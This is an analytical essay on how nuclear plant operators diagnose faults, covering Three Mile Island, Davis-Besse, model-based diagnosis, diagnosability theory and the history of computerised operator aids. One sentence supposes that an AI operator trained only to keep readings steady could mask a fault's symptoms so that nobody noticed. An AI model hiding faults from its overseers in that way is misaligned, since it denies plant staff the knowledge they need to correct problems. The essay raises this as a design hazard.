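The plants were nearly identical, but one crew took about seven times as long as the other to stop the leak, which is evidence that the limit lies in operators' minds. Derivan's explanation is about attention. He stayed back from the panels while others dealt with smaller problems, his boss took over one of the panels, and a slow period gave him time to concentrate. It was also his first reactor shutdown at a commercial plant, so he had no habit of explaining odd readings away. In the discussion below his article, he attributes part of his delay to being able to hold only "one conversation with myself at a time", a limit that a machine might not have.

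If the crew at Three Mile Island had shut the block valve after 20 minutes, the core would probably have survived. The reactor had been near full power, and the core still stayed covered for more than an hour and a half. However, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned, in a memo that the President's Commission quotes, that the Davis-Besse event might well have uncovered the core if it had happened in a reactor at full power. The comparison between the two events is inexact because the crew at Three Mile Island had left a little emergency water flowing.

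The good outcome at Davis-Besse is weaker evidence than the quick diagnosis. The reactor was new and had built up few of the radioactive products that keep fuel hot after a shutdown. In a comment under Devanney's article, Derivan estimates the remaining heat at about 2.2 megawatts across 177 fuel assemblies, or six or seven kitchen toasters' worth in each. He doubts that this would have melted the fuel even if nobody had closed the valve. If he is right, H was so long that the slower crew would also have avoided melting the fuel there.

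The extra slack may also have shortened U. Derivan had his slow period, but by his reading of the Three Mile Island timeline, the crew there almost never had a break from new problems. Tight coupling can therefore both shorten the time operators have and fill it with distractions. An AI operator that could work on many problems at once might avoid the distractions, but it would have no more time before the damage began.

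Quicker thinking would not have prevented the two crews' shared mistake. The President's Commission wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had "improperly interfered" with the emergency cooling. Derivan answers that five licensed operators were involved in the decision and none objected, because their instructors had taught them to do it. The training was correct for a leak from the water-filled part of the system but wrong for a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. In that kind of leak, the water level rises as the pressure falls. Even after the crew closed the block valve, they left the emergency pumps off for almost another half hour.

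Walters, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had the same false belief. After the event, he wrote that the crew had responded correctly for their training, and that he assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. According to Devanney, the training simulator always showed them doing so, and it stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill. An AI operator trained on that simulator would probably have learned to stop the pumps too.

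This looks like one of Downer's epistemic accidents, although the belief was less reasonable than his definition requires. A Belgian engineer named Dopchie had described the effect to the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, and it occurred at the Beznau plant in Switzerland three years later. The people who wrote the training had not taken in this correct account. Their failure of understanding happened years before the accident and far from the control room.

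Two other cases of the same valve failure show how much depended on things other than the operators' ability. In February 1980, an electrical fault at Crystal River in Florida opened the relief valve and held it open while the reactor was at full power. About 70 percent of the readings from one of the main instrument systems were missing or wrong. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980), the operator correctly decided that there was too little information to justify stopping the emergency pumps. This protected the core without a full diagnosis, though about 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the reactor building.

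The operators at Beznau had no better theory of the accident than Derivan did, but they found the stuck valve in about three minutes because a mechanical indicator in their control room showed its actual position.

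## What could any operator work out from the instruments?

Operators can fail to diagnose a fault because the readings are the same as they would be if nothing were wrong. They can also fail when the readings are enough to identify the fault, because working out which faults fit them takes too long. AI can help by doing that work faster, but it can't detect a fault that leaves the readings unchanged unless it gets a new measurement, as the Beznau operators did from their valve indicator, or carries out a test.

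### Searching for the faults that fit

In model-based diagnosis, a computer program works backwards from instrument readings to faults. It predicts the readings from a description of how each part of a machine behaves when it works properly, compares them with the real ones, and looks for sets of broken parts that would explain the differences. Earlier programs looked for a single broken part, but the one de Kleer and Williams (1987) described in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* could also handle compound faults, in which two or more faults are present at once. The symptoms of a compound fault may differ from the sum of those each fault would produce alone.

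Their worked example is a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so each should put out 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should show 12. A2 does, but A1 shows 10.

The program predicted 12 at A1 on the assumption that M1, M2 and A1 all work. A1 shows 10, so at least one of those three is broken. De Kleer and Williams call such a set, whose members cannot all be working, a conflict. A second conflict is harder to spot. If M1, M3 and both adders work, M2 must be putting out 4, because M1 supplies 6 of the 10 at A1. A2 should then show 10, the sum of 4 from M2 and 6 from M3, but it shows 12. So at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is broken.

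A diagnosis has to include at least one part from every conflict. The minimal sets that do so are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. In the last pair, one fault hides the other. If M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8, then A2 shows 12, the correct value. A technician who assumed that only one part had broken would never consider this pair.

The program then chooses what to measure next. It gives each possible diagnosis a probability p and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when many diagnoses are about equally likely and zero when only one is left. It picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy afterwards. If A1 and M1 are equally likely and the pairs are too unlikely to matter, the entropy is one bit. Measuring the output of M1 reduces it to zero, because a reading of 4 means that M1 is broken and a reading of 6 means that A1 is. Measuring the output of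 M2 would not reduce it, because the reading should be 6 under either diagnosis. The program looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gave a general theory of the same problem. Both approaches need only a description of how a part works, not a list of the ways it can break. This matters for normal accidents because such a program can identify a valve as faulty even if it has failed in a way nobody has seen before.

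### Forty-one billion combinations

The difficulty is the number of combinations. A machine with n parts has n!/(k!(n − k)!) different sets of k parts. The table shows the numbers for 1,000 parts and how long a computer would need if it took one millisecond to check each set.

| Parts broken at once | Sets to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | About 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | About 46 hours |
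| 4 | About 41.4 billion | About 479 days |

In the two hours before the first fuel rods burst at Three Mile Island, a single computer could have checked every pair of faults but not every set of three. Ten thousand computers working in parallel could check every set of four in about 70 minutes, but would need more than nine days to check every set of five. Each extra fault multiplies the work by a few hundred, so faster hardware only increases the size of the sets that can be checked in time by one or two faults.

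Four faults is a realistic number. At Three Mile Island the relief valve stuck and the two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. The Special Inquiry Group, which investigated the accident for the NRC, describes a fourth fault in *The Accident and Its Analysis*. A surge of water had apparently broken an air line in the secondary circuit, and the operators could not regain control of the water level in the condenser.

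A program wouldn't need to check every set, though, because the conflicts rule out most of them immediately and it can check the likeliest explanations first. Suppose that each of the 1,000 parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken at any moment, and that parts fail independently. When something is broken, there is about a 95 percent chance that only one part is broken, and less than a 0.2 percent chance that three or more are. A program that checked single faults and then pairs would find the answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, in about eight minutes.

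Those figures depend on components failing independently, which is doubtful in the accidents that matter here. If the two feedwater valves failed independently, the chance of finding both closed would be 1 in 100 million. But staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. If they forgot to reopen them, which is one of the more likely explanations, a single slip disabled both lines. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. A program that assumed independence would not consider that pair of faults until late in its search. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that their method could account for dependent faults only with a great deal of data.

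Hierarchy can reduce the work much further. Suppose the 1,000 parts form 20 subsystems of 50. If readings at the boundaries show that four subsystems are misbehaving, and each contains one fault the program can look for separately, it has 4 × 50 = 200 parts to check instead of 41.4 billion sets of four parts. This works only if the program knows the connections through which the subsystems affect one another. De Kleer and Williams say their program's efficiency depends on weak connections between parts, which circuit designers usually provide on purpose. The parts of a plant that is interactively complex in Perrow's sense are not weakly connected, so the search is slowest in the plants where operators most need help.

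*Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions* describes this link between structure and effort mathematically. Its algorithm has guarantees that depend on how the parts of the system connect. The computation required also falls as the observations become more informative, and in the best case it grows only in proportion to the size of the system, whatever its structure. So a new sensor can reduce the computation needed as well as provide missing information.

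Such a guarantee is unlikely for the general problem. *The computational complexity of abduction* shows that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard. Every known method takes exponentially longer on the hardest cases as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that a better one exists. This limit applies to AI operators too, but a plant may rarely produce the hardest cases. A classifier trained on past faults can also suggest a likely answer without a search, and engineers can simulate many combinations of faults in advance.

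I worry more about the description of the plant than about the size of the search. Model-based diagnosis assumes the description is correct and attributes any mismatch to faulty parts. A program given a description of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* with no path from the pump room to the engine room would have attributed the fire to a part that hadn't caused it, or found no explanation. The description can include assumptions such as "there are no short circuits", which the program can then reject, but somebody has to think of them. Checking all 41.4 billion sets would not help if the real cause were missing from every one.

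### Two sequences that look alike

An operator with unlimited computing power and a perfect description of the system could still be unable to tell what had happened. Engineers call a system diagnosable if an observer can identify every fault of a given kind from the available observations within a bounded delay. Meera Sampath and several co-authors defined this formally in 1995 for systems modeled as sequences of events, some visible and some hidden. Their definition requires a fixed number n such that, once n more events have followed any fault of that kind, every possible sequence with the same visible events also contains a fault of that kind.

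A relief valve with a lamp wired to the command, like the one at Three Mile Island, fails this test:

| | What happens | What the lamp shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Working valve** | Command to open, valve opens, command to close, valve closes | On, off |
| **Faulty valve** | Command to open, valve opens, command to close, valve sticks open | On, off |

If the lamp is the only instrument, the two sequences look identical however long the operator waits. If an alarm on the drain tank always sounds within two events of the valve sticking, and never otherwise, the faulty sequence becomes "on, off, alarm" and the system is diagnosable. But if a leak from some other valve can also set off the alarm, the two explanations look alike again.

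Engineers who have a model of a system can check, before building it, whether a fault could be undetectable from its instrument readings. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) reviews the methods, which amount to checking whether the model allows two endless sequences, one with the fault and one without, that produce the same observations. The paper covers models that include exact timings as well as those that record only the order of events.

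Even in a diagnosable plant, the reading that identifies a fault may come too late. The time needed to understand the failure, U, is at least the wait for the first reading that distinguishes the fault from a harmless condition that had produced the same readings until then. If a tank takes 30 minutes to overflow and the core lasts 20, the tank's overflow alarm makes the fault diagnosable, but it sounds 10 minutes too late to save the core.

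### What the readings at Three Mile Island were worth

Most readings make one explanation more likely without ruling out the others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that the valve is stuck, after a reading, equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

(chance of the reading if the valve is stuck) ÷ (chance of the reading if the valve is closed)

The lamp goes dark when the command ends, whether the valve has closed or is stuck open. A dark lamp therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and it doesn't change the odds for any reasoner who knows how the lamp is wired, however intelligent. The crew thought the lamp showed the valve's position, so they treated an uninformative reading as strong evidence that the valve had closed.

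Other readings were stronger evidence. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. The starting odds that the valve has stuck open are 1 to 50. If it has, the drain pipe has a 90 percent chance of being hot. If the valve is closed, that chance is 10 percent in a plant with no earlier leak, but 75 percent in a plant where a valve has been leaking for weeks. Pressure in the drain tank has a 90 percent chance of being high if the valve is stuck open and a 2 percent chance if it is closed.

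| Reading added | Odds of a stuck valve, no earlier leak | Odds of a stuck valve, known leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Lamp is dark (× 1) | 1 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Drain pipe is hot (× 9 or × 1.2) | 9 to 50 | 1.2 to 50 |
| Drain-tank pressure is high (× 45) | About 8 to 1 | About 1.1 to 1 |

Without the earlier leak, the hot pipe would raise the chance of a stuck valve from 2 percent to 15 percent, and the tank pressure would then raise it to 89 percent. With the leak, the hot pipe hardly changes the chance, which is 52 percent after both readings. The owners had made the thermometer on the pipe much less useful by running the plant with a leaking valve.

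The actual record is similar. An alarm for high temperature in the drain pipe came 30 seconds after the turbine shut down, but the Special Inquiry Group points out that the known leakage and the valve's brief, proper opening would have accounted for it. The overloaded printer also took several minutes to print the alarm. The water temperature in the drain tank was ambiguous too, because leakage had already warmed the water.

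Pressure in the tank was probably a better clue. After about three and a half minutes, the tank's own relief valve began to open from time to time, and the tank overflowed into the sump. Steam and water may have been entering the tank at up to 20 pounds per second. A leak that had lasted for weeks, plus a few seconds of normal venting, is a poor explanation for that. The valve began opening about a minute before the crew cut back the emergency pumps, but they couldn't see the tank's gauges. An AI operator connected to those gauges would have had the reading immediately.

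It would also have needed to know how the tank behaved when a valve was leaking. The table assumes the leak does not affect the tank pressure. If the leak made high pressure ten times as likely with the valve closed, the ratio would fall from 45 to 4.5, and the chance of a stuck valve would be only about 10 percent. The same leak heated the pipe and flowed into the tank, so a program that multiplied the two ratios as though they were independent would overestimate the chance of a stuck valve.

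If the relief valve had closed, water from the emergency pumps should have made the pressure climb again, according to the Special Inquiry Group. Yet the main gauges showed that the pressure did not rise and even drifted down. In model-based diagnosis, this is a conflict, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the readings, and one of those assumptions is that the valve had closed. An operator with an accurate model of the plant could have suspected the valve within a few minutes.

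I don't think missing information was the main obstacle with the stuck valve. The relevant readings existed, though some were out of view and the crew's training gave them the wrong model for interpreting the rest. Suspicion would also have been enough reason to close the block valve. Closing it would have carried little risk, because two safety valves would still have protected the system from high pressure.

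But no instrument measured the depth of water over the core, and the gauge the operators used instead had become misleading. The President's Commission found that several other instruments went off the top or bottom of their scales during the accident, because nobody had designed them to follow one. A needle at the end of its scale shows only that the true value is somewhere beyond it, so even a cleverer operator couldn't work out the value from that needle alone.

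### Faulty sensors, extra sensors and tests

Sensors also break, so a serious diagnosis has to consider that they may be at fault. In *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) reviewed studies and operating experience for the NRC. They found that instrument and control faults were common in plants with digital systems, and that a deteriorating sensor could make operators believe something had gone wrong in the plant when nothing had. The crew at Three Mile Island made the opposite mistake when they dismissed the signs of a real explosion. Counting sensors as parts also makes the search longer. Adding 500 sensors to the 1,000 parts raises the number of sets of four about fivefold, to 210 billion.

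A new sensor is usually still worth having. Suppose engineers fit one that measures the valve's actual position and is right 98 percent of the time. When it reads "open", the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49, which raises the original odds of 1 to 50 almost to even. If a second, equally accurate sensor agrees, the odds rise to about 48 to 1, but only if the two sensors fail independently. If they share a power supply, one electrical fault can corrupt both, and the second reading adds very little. At Crystal River, the operator lost most of one system's readings at once.

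Operators can also get information by acting and watching the result. At Three Mile Island, closing the block valve was a test as well as a remedy, because a recovery in pressure would mean that water had been escaping through it. The crew could have tried this at any time.

Tests in a running plant are harder to interpret than measurements on a circuit board. De Kleer and Williams's program assumes that taking a measurement does not affect the device and that a reading remains true once taken. Neither assumption is reliable in a reactor that is losing water. When the crew isolated a steam generator, they were in effect testing their theory that a tube had burst, and the result misled them. Tests also take time, which adds to U.

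A test can also do damage. The feedwater valves may have been left closed after a test of the pumps they blocked. An AI operator that opened and closed valves to see what happened could leave a safeguard disabled in the same way, or push a plant with little slack closer to harm. It would have to weigh the information it expected to gain against the chance of making things worse, and the entropy formula measures only the expected information.

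Control systems affect what an operator can diagnose even when nobody is running a test. A pump that automatically empties a sump, as one did at Three Mile Island, removes some of the water that would reveal a leak. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) observe in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that engineers often design the controls and the diagnostic system separately. They propose designing the two together, so that the controller can avoid sequences of actions that would hide a fault. An AI operator that both controls and diagnoses a plant could do this if its designers made it a goal. One trained only to keep the readings steady might learn to correct the symptoms of a fault so well that nobody noticed the fault.

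### Does a complex plant need an equally complex operator?

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a controller faces D different disturbances and can make R different responses, and that for any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The controller then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes will occur. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs 12 responses.

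The controller also needs enough different signals to choose among its responses. If a dark lamp is its only signal, it has to respond in the same way whether the valve is stuck or closed. An AI operator therefore gains nothing from having a vast number of internal states if it has the same few valves to turn and the same uninformative lamp to watch.

The law does not imply that an operator must be as complex as the plant, or that no operator could be complex enough for a nuclear reactor, because its condition often fails. One response can deal with many disturbances. Dropping the control rods stops the nuclear reaction whether the trouble began in a pump, a valve or the turbine. Slack also helps, since a steam generator that takes half an hour to boil dry absorbs many small disturbances without any response. The law also does not cover speed, so a controller with all 12 responses can still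 lose control of the plant by choosing too slowly.

An operator only needs to tell faults apart when they require different actions, and there may be far fewer possible actions than possible faults. If two faults both call for closing the block valve, it doesn't matter which one has occurred. But the operator does need to distinguish a leak through the relief valve from a leak through one of the safety valves, because closing the block valve stops only the relief valve leak.

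## What did computer aids for nuclear operators achieve after Three Mile Island?

At Three Mile Island, a computer could have gathered the scattered evidence of a stuck valve in one place. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every US nuclear plant to have a display that did some of this, and engineers in several countries built operator aids that did more. An operator aid is a computer system that filters alarms, suggests a diagnosis or recommends actions, but leaves people to act. If it works, it shortens U, the time operators need to understand a failure.

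### A compulsory display

The NRC approved the safety parameter display system for all plants in November 1980 and clarified the requirement in December 1982. The system was meant to help operators determine a plant's safety status quickly and reliably, according to the ten-year review *Safety parameter display systems*. NRC's *Reviewing the Safety Parameter Display System* (1984) links the need for it to Three Mile Island and to the large amounts of data operators have to process when something goes wrong. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* calls it a detection aid that gives an integrated overview. It could show a crew that the plant was in trouble, but the crew still had to find the cause.

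A typical design monitors a few functions that keep the reactor safe. *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (Rouse, Kisner and colleagues, 1984) uses a hypothetical example with six: control of the nuclear reaction, the amount of water in the primary circuit, the soundness of the reactor vessel, core cooling, a place for the heat to go, and the containment building. A real system from Wisconsin Electric Power also covered six functions. For each one, the computer worked through a branching set of conditions, then either showed that the function was satisfied or pointed to a recovery procedure.

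The crew at Three Mile Island misjudged the amount of water because they relied on the pressurizer level. A new screen showing the same level would have misled them just as badly, so a useful display needed a better measurement. *Nuclear power and electronics* (1985), an International Atomic Energy Agency summary of West German work, describes some aids that calculated quantities no instrument measured directly.

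### Matching alarms to trees drawn in advance

Work on automatic diagnosis had begun before the accident. Britain's Oldbury nuclear station, commissioned in 1968, had a computer that analysed alarms, and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) started its own project in 1976. Three of the project's engineers, Meijer, Frogner and Long, presented the result in Munich in December 1979. GRS, West Germany's reactor safety organisation, published their paper in the proceedings, *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980).

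Their disturbance analysis system reads the plant's signals once a second and compares them with high and low limits. When a reading crosses a limit, the program looks for an explanation. For simple cases, it uses a table that links a reading or cluster of readings to a message. For the others, it uses cause-consequence trees, which engineers draw in advance. Each tree specifies which readings should go out of range in a disturbance, in what order, and the minimum time between them. If the live readings match part of a tree, the program shows the operators the messages attached to that part and the message likely to come next.

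In the paper's worked example, two components change state at the start. The program shows the messages for both and warns that an instrument will read low, which happens one second later. At 11 seconds, another reading goes high, and the program warns that one more will go high too. That happens at 41 seconds, so the operators get 30 seconds' notice.

Sensors fail too, so the program can accept a branch of a tree even when one reading does not fit, on the assumption that the sensor is wrong or that the equipment did not respond as expected. Meijer and his co-authors recommended allowing only one such "hole" in a branch, and certain primary readings always had to match.

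Suppose this program had been running at Three Mile Island, and an engineer had drawn its tree for a leak from the crew's written procedure, which wrongly listed a falling pressurizer level as a sign of one. If the other readings had matched, the program might have reported a leak anyway by treating the working level gauge as broken. If the engineer had made the level a primary reading, the program would have ruled out a leak, as the crew did. A tree based on Michelson's memo would have been right, but the engineer would have had to know about the memo. The EPRI team simulated some events typical of Three Mile Island, but those events were well known by then.

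The method is therefore limited to disturbances that somebody has foreseen and, in practice, had time to model. The EPRI team identified 63 disturbances across a feedwater system and a component cooling system, modelled 25 of them, and thoroughly tested nine on a training simulator, one at a time. Those 63 disturbances can form 1,953 pairs. If two faults produce separate symptoms, each might match its own tree, but if one hides or reverses a symptom of the other, they may match neither tree.

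Feedback made even single faults difficult to model. In the feedwater system, a fault's effects depended on the plant's earlier state, whether the part failed suddenly or gradually, and whether the controllers were in manual mode. The engineers conceded that a tree bore only a "rather remote resemblance" to such a system. Perrow lists feedback loops among the features of complex systems, so the trees matched worst the kind of plant where his theory predicts the most trouble.

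### Twelve aids in the early 1980s

Rouse and colleagues carried out their study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC. It includes a survey of twelve aids that did more than rearrange existing data. The survey relied on what manufacturers and developers wrote in answer to a long questionnaire, and the researchers admitted that the results were often shallow. Five of the aids show the range:

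| Aid | Developer | What it did or would do | Stage reported in 1982–83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DMA** | Savannah River Laboratory | Matched patterns of alarms to about 40 alarm trees | Under test at a production reactor |
| **STAR** | GRS | Traced a disturbance back through stored fault trees | Running at the Grafenrheinfeld plant, outside the control room |
| **HALO** | Halden Reactor Project, Norway | Hid expected alarms and reported expected actions that did not happen | At Halden's experimental facility |
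| **DASS III** | EPRI | Would combine 14 functions, from checking sensors to predicting disturbances | In laboratory development |
| **ESSS** | Ebasco Services | Would look for early signs of trouble in the history of many readings | Seeking a client to fund a prototype |

The designers named problems that Perrow would have recognised. Crews faced too many alarms and could not always tell which ones mattered. Data arrived too fast and with too little structure, and separate systems did not share information well. Crews could notice a small deviation too late, or reach the wrong diagnosis even with ample time. Written procedures could not cover every combination of events.

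The aids were meant to group and suppress alarms, check sensors, track trends, retrieve procedures, identify the cause of a disturbance and predict its spread, though no single aid did all of this. After a reactor shuts down, many alarms report only expected events. HALO suppressed those alarms and raised one if a required automatic action failed to occur. At Three Mile Island, this could have revealed the blocked feedwater lines within seconds if HALO's designers had programmed it to check for flow. If it had checked only that the pumps were running, it would have missed the blockage, as the operator did.

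When the plant's signals matched none of STAR's stored descriptions, it reported an unanticipated situation to the operator. This could help a crew who are sure of a familiar explanation, although it does not give them an alternative. It also depends on accurate descriptions, since an error in one would look the same as a new kind of accident. In the discussion at Munich, the developers said that their diagrams represented the plant only roughly, though well enough, and that it was hard to say whether they were valid. At that time STAR covered only the feedwater system.

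Most designers were reluctant to let an aid control the plant directly. The exception was ESSS, which its developers described as an artificial intelligence system that could learn and criticise itself. It would have been able to shut down the reactor without an operator, so it would have been an AI operator and not just an aid. Its developers thought users should have little or no involvement. As of January 1983, they had not installed it anywhere.

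### Missing evidence of reliability

Several designers told Rouse and colleagues they aimed for equipment that worked 99 percent of the time, but most could not say how often their aids failed or how long repairs took. STAR's developers wanted it to be 100 times as reliable as a human, but gave no failure rate.

DMA was an exception. Its host computer failed about once a month and took two hours to repair, while the scanner that read the instruments failed about once a week and took ten minutes. These figures imply that DMA was available about 99.6 percent of the time. That is respectable, but it measures only whether the equipment was running. Operators would also need to know how often a diagnosis was right, particularly when several things had failed, to decide how far to trust it, and the questionnaire did not cover that.

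DMA's data sheet also describes a side effect of relying on computers. A couple of times, the supply voltage fell to about 88 percent of normal, both of the plant's safety computers stopped working, and the reactor shut down. The shutdowns were safe, but no fault in the reactor had caused them.

Few designers had considered how their aids would fit with existing procedures. They often said an aid would reduce operators' workload, but none could name a task it would eliminate. STAR added several tasks, including checking its conclusions and reporting to a technical adviser. Its developers had found that operators could hardly follow its conclusions if they lacked one piece of the reasoning, so they let operators trace each step. Tracing the steps takes time, which counts towards U.

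### Did the aids improve diagnosis?

The best place to test such aids was Halden, an international research project in Norway with a reactor, a separate plant simulator and a pool of about 18 operators. *Report of Foreign Travel of H. E. Knee* (Knee, 1989) describes a visit there on behalf of Oak Ridge. By 1989 Halden had eight aids finished or in development, and it was building ISACS, a system to combine them. The aids' functions ranged from planning control rod movements to guiding operators through procedures. The only gap was planning what to do during a disturbance.

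One of these aids, DISKET, was an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute developed it to diagnose faults from alarms and other signals. In the spring of 1991, Halden tested it with nuclear plant operators on a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor, the same general type as the one at Three Mile Island. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators using DISKET made better diagnoses and searched more directly and much more narrowly than those working without it.

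A narrow search is efficient if the rules contain the right answer, but otherwise the operators will have examined fewer alternatives by the time they discover the mistake. Knee reports that Halden's staff had already seen some operators "blindly relying" on DISKET's diagnosis. The staff thought better training would reduce the problem. The crew at Three Mile Island had also followed a narrow line of reasoning, which they had learned in training. A program could lead every crew that used it to the same wrong diagnosis.

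Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built a program that detected faults in a simulated nuclear plant and inferred their causes and consequences. They tested it on failures that were harder than usual. One group of operators used the program, while a control group did the same task in a model of a normally equipped control room. The researchers had thought the program might help by supplying useful information, or hinder by leaving operators with too little to do or giving them another system to understand and check.

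The aided group did better at diagnosing malfunctions with several causes and malfunctions they had not practised in training. This is the most encouraging result for the question of normal accidents, because it concerns compound faults. However, the summary of the experiment does not establish whether the program's own model covered the faults that the operators had not practised. If it did, the experiment shows that a program can supply knowledge that operators lack, which would still have helped at Three Mile Island, but not that it can diagnose a failure its designers had not foreseen.

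### Displays that do not name a fault

Another group of researchers tried to help operators with unforeseen events by designing displays that leave out the diagnosis. These ecological displays show the physical relations that govern a plant, such as the balance between the mass and energy entering a section and leaving it. A leak disturbs this balance, so the display can show its effects even if nobody has written a rule for it. The operators have to work out the cause, but the display does not steer them towards a particular answer.

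*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of this at Halden with six licensed crews. The crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. The new ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers scored only the turbine operator in each crew. They compared three types of display: computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and the ecological displays.

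Each crew trained for six hours on the first day, had a refresher on the second and then worked through six scenarios over two days. Crews could resolve three of the scenarios by following plant procedures, but the other three involved failures that the procedures did not cover. In every scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, during which an alert operator could detect the problem. The crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. An expert watched and awarded up to three points for each item on a list of desirable actions. The operators also rated the difficulty of the work, and the researchers used these ratings to adjust the scores.

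The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Elsewhere the differences between displays were negligible. The combined effect of display, type of scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. The type of display made no significant difference on average across all situations (p = 0.41).

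The main finding rests on only six runs per display, because each turbine operator used each display once in an unforeseen scenario. The researchers had also designed the events and prepared model solutions, so the events were unforeseen only by the people who wrote the plant's procedures. Still, the result came from licensed operators on a realistic simulator, and it agreed with earlier laboratory work on ecological displays.

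This result is also easy to interpret in terms of U. The displays helped operators notice sooner that something was wrong, which is the first part of understanding a failure. They did not measurably help with the later parts, although the theory behind them predicted they would. The crew at Three Mile Island knew within seconds that something had happened, and needed more help with understanding the rest.

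### Idaho's prototype

Idaho National Laboratory returned to the problem in the 2010s with its Computerized Operator Support System. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues explain in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (2015) that operators sometimes cannot diagnose and respond to a fault before automatic protection shuts the plant down. The shutdown is safe but expensive. Faster diagnosis could keep the plant running, so the system was aimed at production as much as safety. Both demonstration scenarios involved a leak of primary coolant outside the containment building, which would force a shutdown unless the crew stopped it very quickly.

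The original version only simulated its connection to a fault-finding program, but later versions had a real one. *Computerized operator support system* (2015) describes a mathematical model of the plant system that adjusts the amount and chemistry of the primary water. The model is based on enthalpy, a measure of the water's heat energy, and the fault-finding program uses it to detect and diagnose failed components. The support system then recommends a remedy and leads the operator through a computer-based procedure. This is closer to the model-based diagnosis of de Kleer and Williams than to a library of trees, because physical laws determine which readings are inconsistent.

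*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) shows a warning from a later version of the program about one of the valves that admit steam to the turbine. The program identified the valve as faulty because the turbine pressure did not agree with the valve's reported position and the flow of steam. A similar check at Three Mile Island would have compared the relief valve's "closed" signal with the pressure in the drain tank.

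The 2017 report covers two simulator studies with a total of three licensed crews. Argonne National Laboratory supplied the fault-finding program, PROAID, and the system tested in the second study also covered the turbine controls. The studies produced feedback from operators and guidance for the designers. Three crews can reveal many faults in a design but are too few to measure how much time the system saves or how often it misleads people. One issue in the second study was cognitive tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one thing and miss others. The users of DISKET had also narrowed their search.

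The operators who saw the 2015 demonstration, 36 years after Three Mile Island, liked the system and asked for more functions. The Idaho developers planned for future versions to diagnose components that fail at the same time and to find remedies for two faults together. Methods for multiple faults had existed since the 1980s, and Sassen and colleagues had tested an aid on such faults in 1994, so the practical prototypes were far behind the methods.

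### Why did so few diagnostic aids reach the control room?

Of the twelve aids that Rouse and colleagues examined, three were installed and working at a plant, two were on plant simulators, two were prototypes, and the rest were still concepts or laboratory projects. Operators might not have access even to an installed aid. GRS kept STAR out of the control room during testing so that it would not influence them. In 1989 Halden's staff told Knee that none of their research on displays and aids had been used in their own reactor's control room, although that reactor had no turbines and was very different from the plant simulated in their research. In 2022, *An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System* reported a test on 24 fault cases in which the program received 141 signals every second from a simulator of China's Ningde plant, not from the plant itself.

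Regulation explains part of this. US plants had to have a safety parameter display system (SPDS), but nobody required them to have a diagnosis program. Rouse and colleagues quote a passage from an NRC document: adding diagnostic techniques to the display "must not compromise the primary SPDS function". Such additions were also subject to advance review. An owner who bought only the display met the requirement and avoided the extra review. The recovery procedures linked to some of these displays also worked without a diagnosis, which made a diagnosis program less necessary.

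Diagnosis programs took a lot of work to build. GRS needed a lot of experience to draw STAR's diagrams for one system, and it had help from Kraftwerk Union, which built the plant. Knee reports that the version of DISKET Halden demonstrated took about four person-years to develop, and the program for guiding operators through procedures took about nine. A plant with different pipes and instruments would need at least some of the modelling redone.

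Connecting the program was difficult too. Ulrich and colleagues explain that in a traditional control room, a separate wire links each indicator to its sensor, and no computer combines the readings. Owners had to connect those signals to the new computer, sometimes add sensors, and find a cool, clean room with steady power. At Grafenrheinfeld, dust got into the computer room. Many installations would have taken several scheduled plant outages to complete.

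According to Ulrich and colleagues, the nuclear industry concentrated on making disturbances less frequent, through more reliable and redundant equipment, instead of improving operators' responses to them. This was sensible for component failure accidents, but its value against normal accidents is less certain, since Perrow argued that extra safety devices can add complexity.

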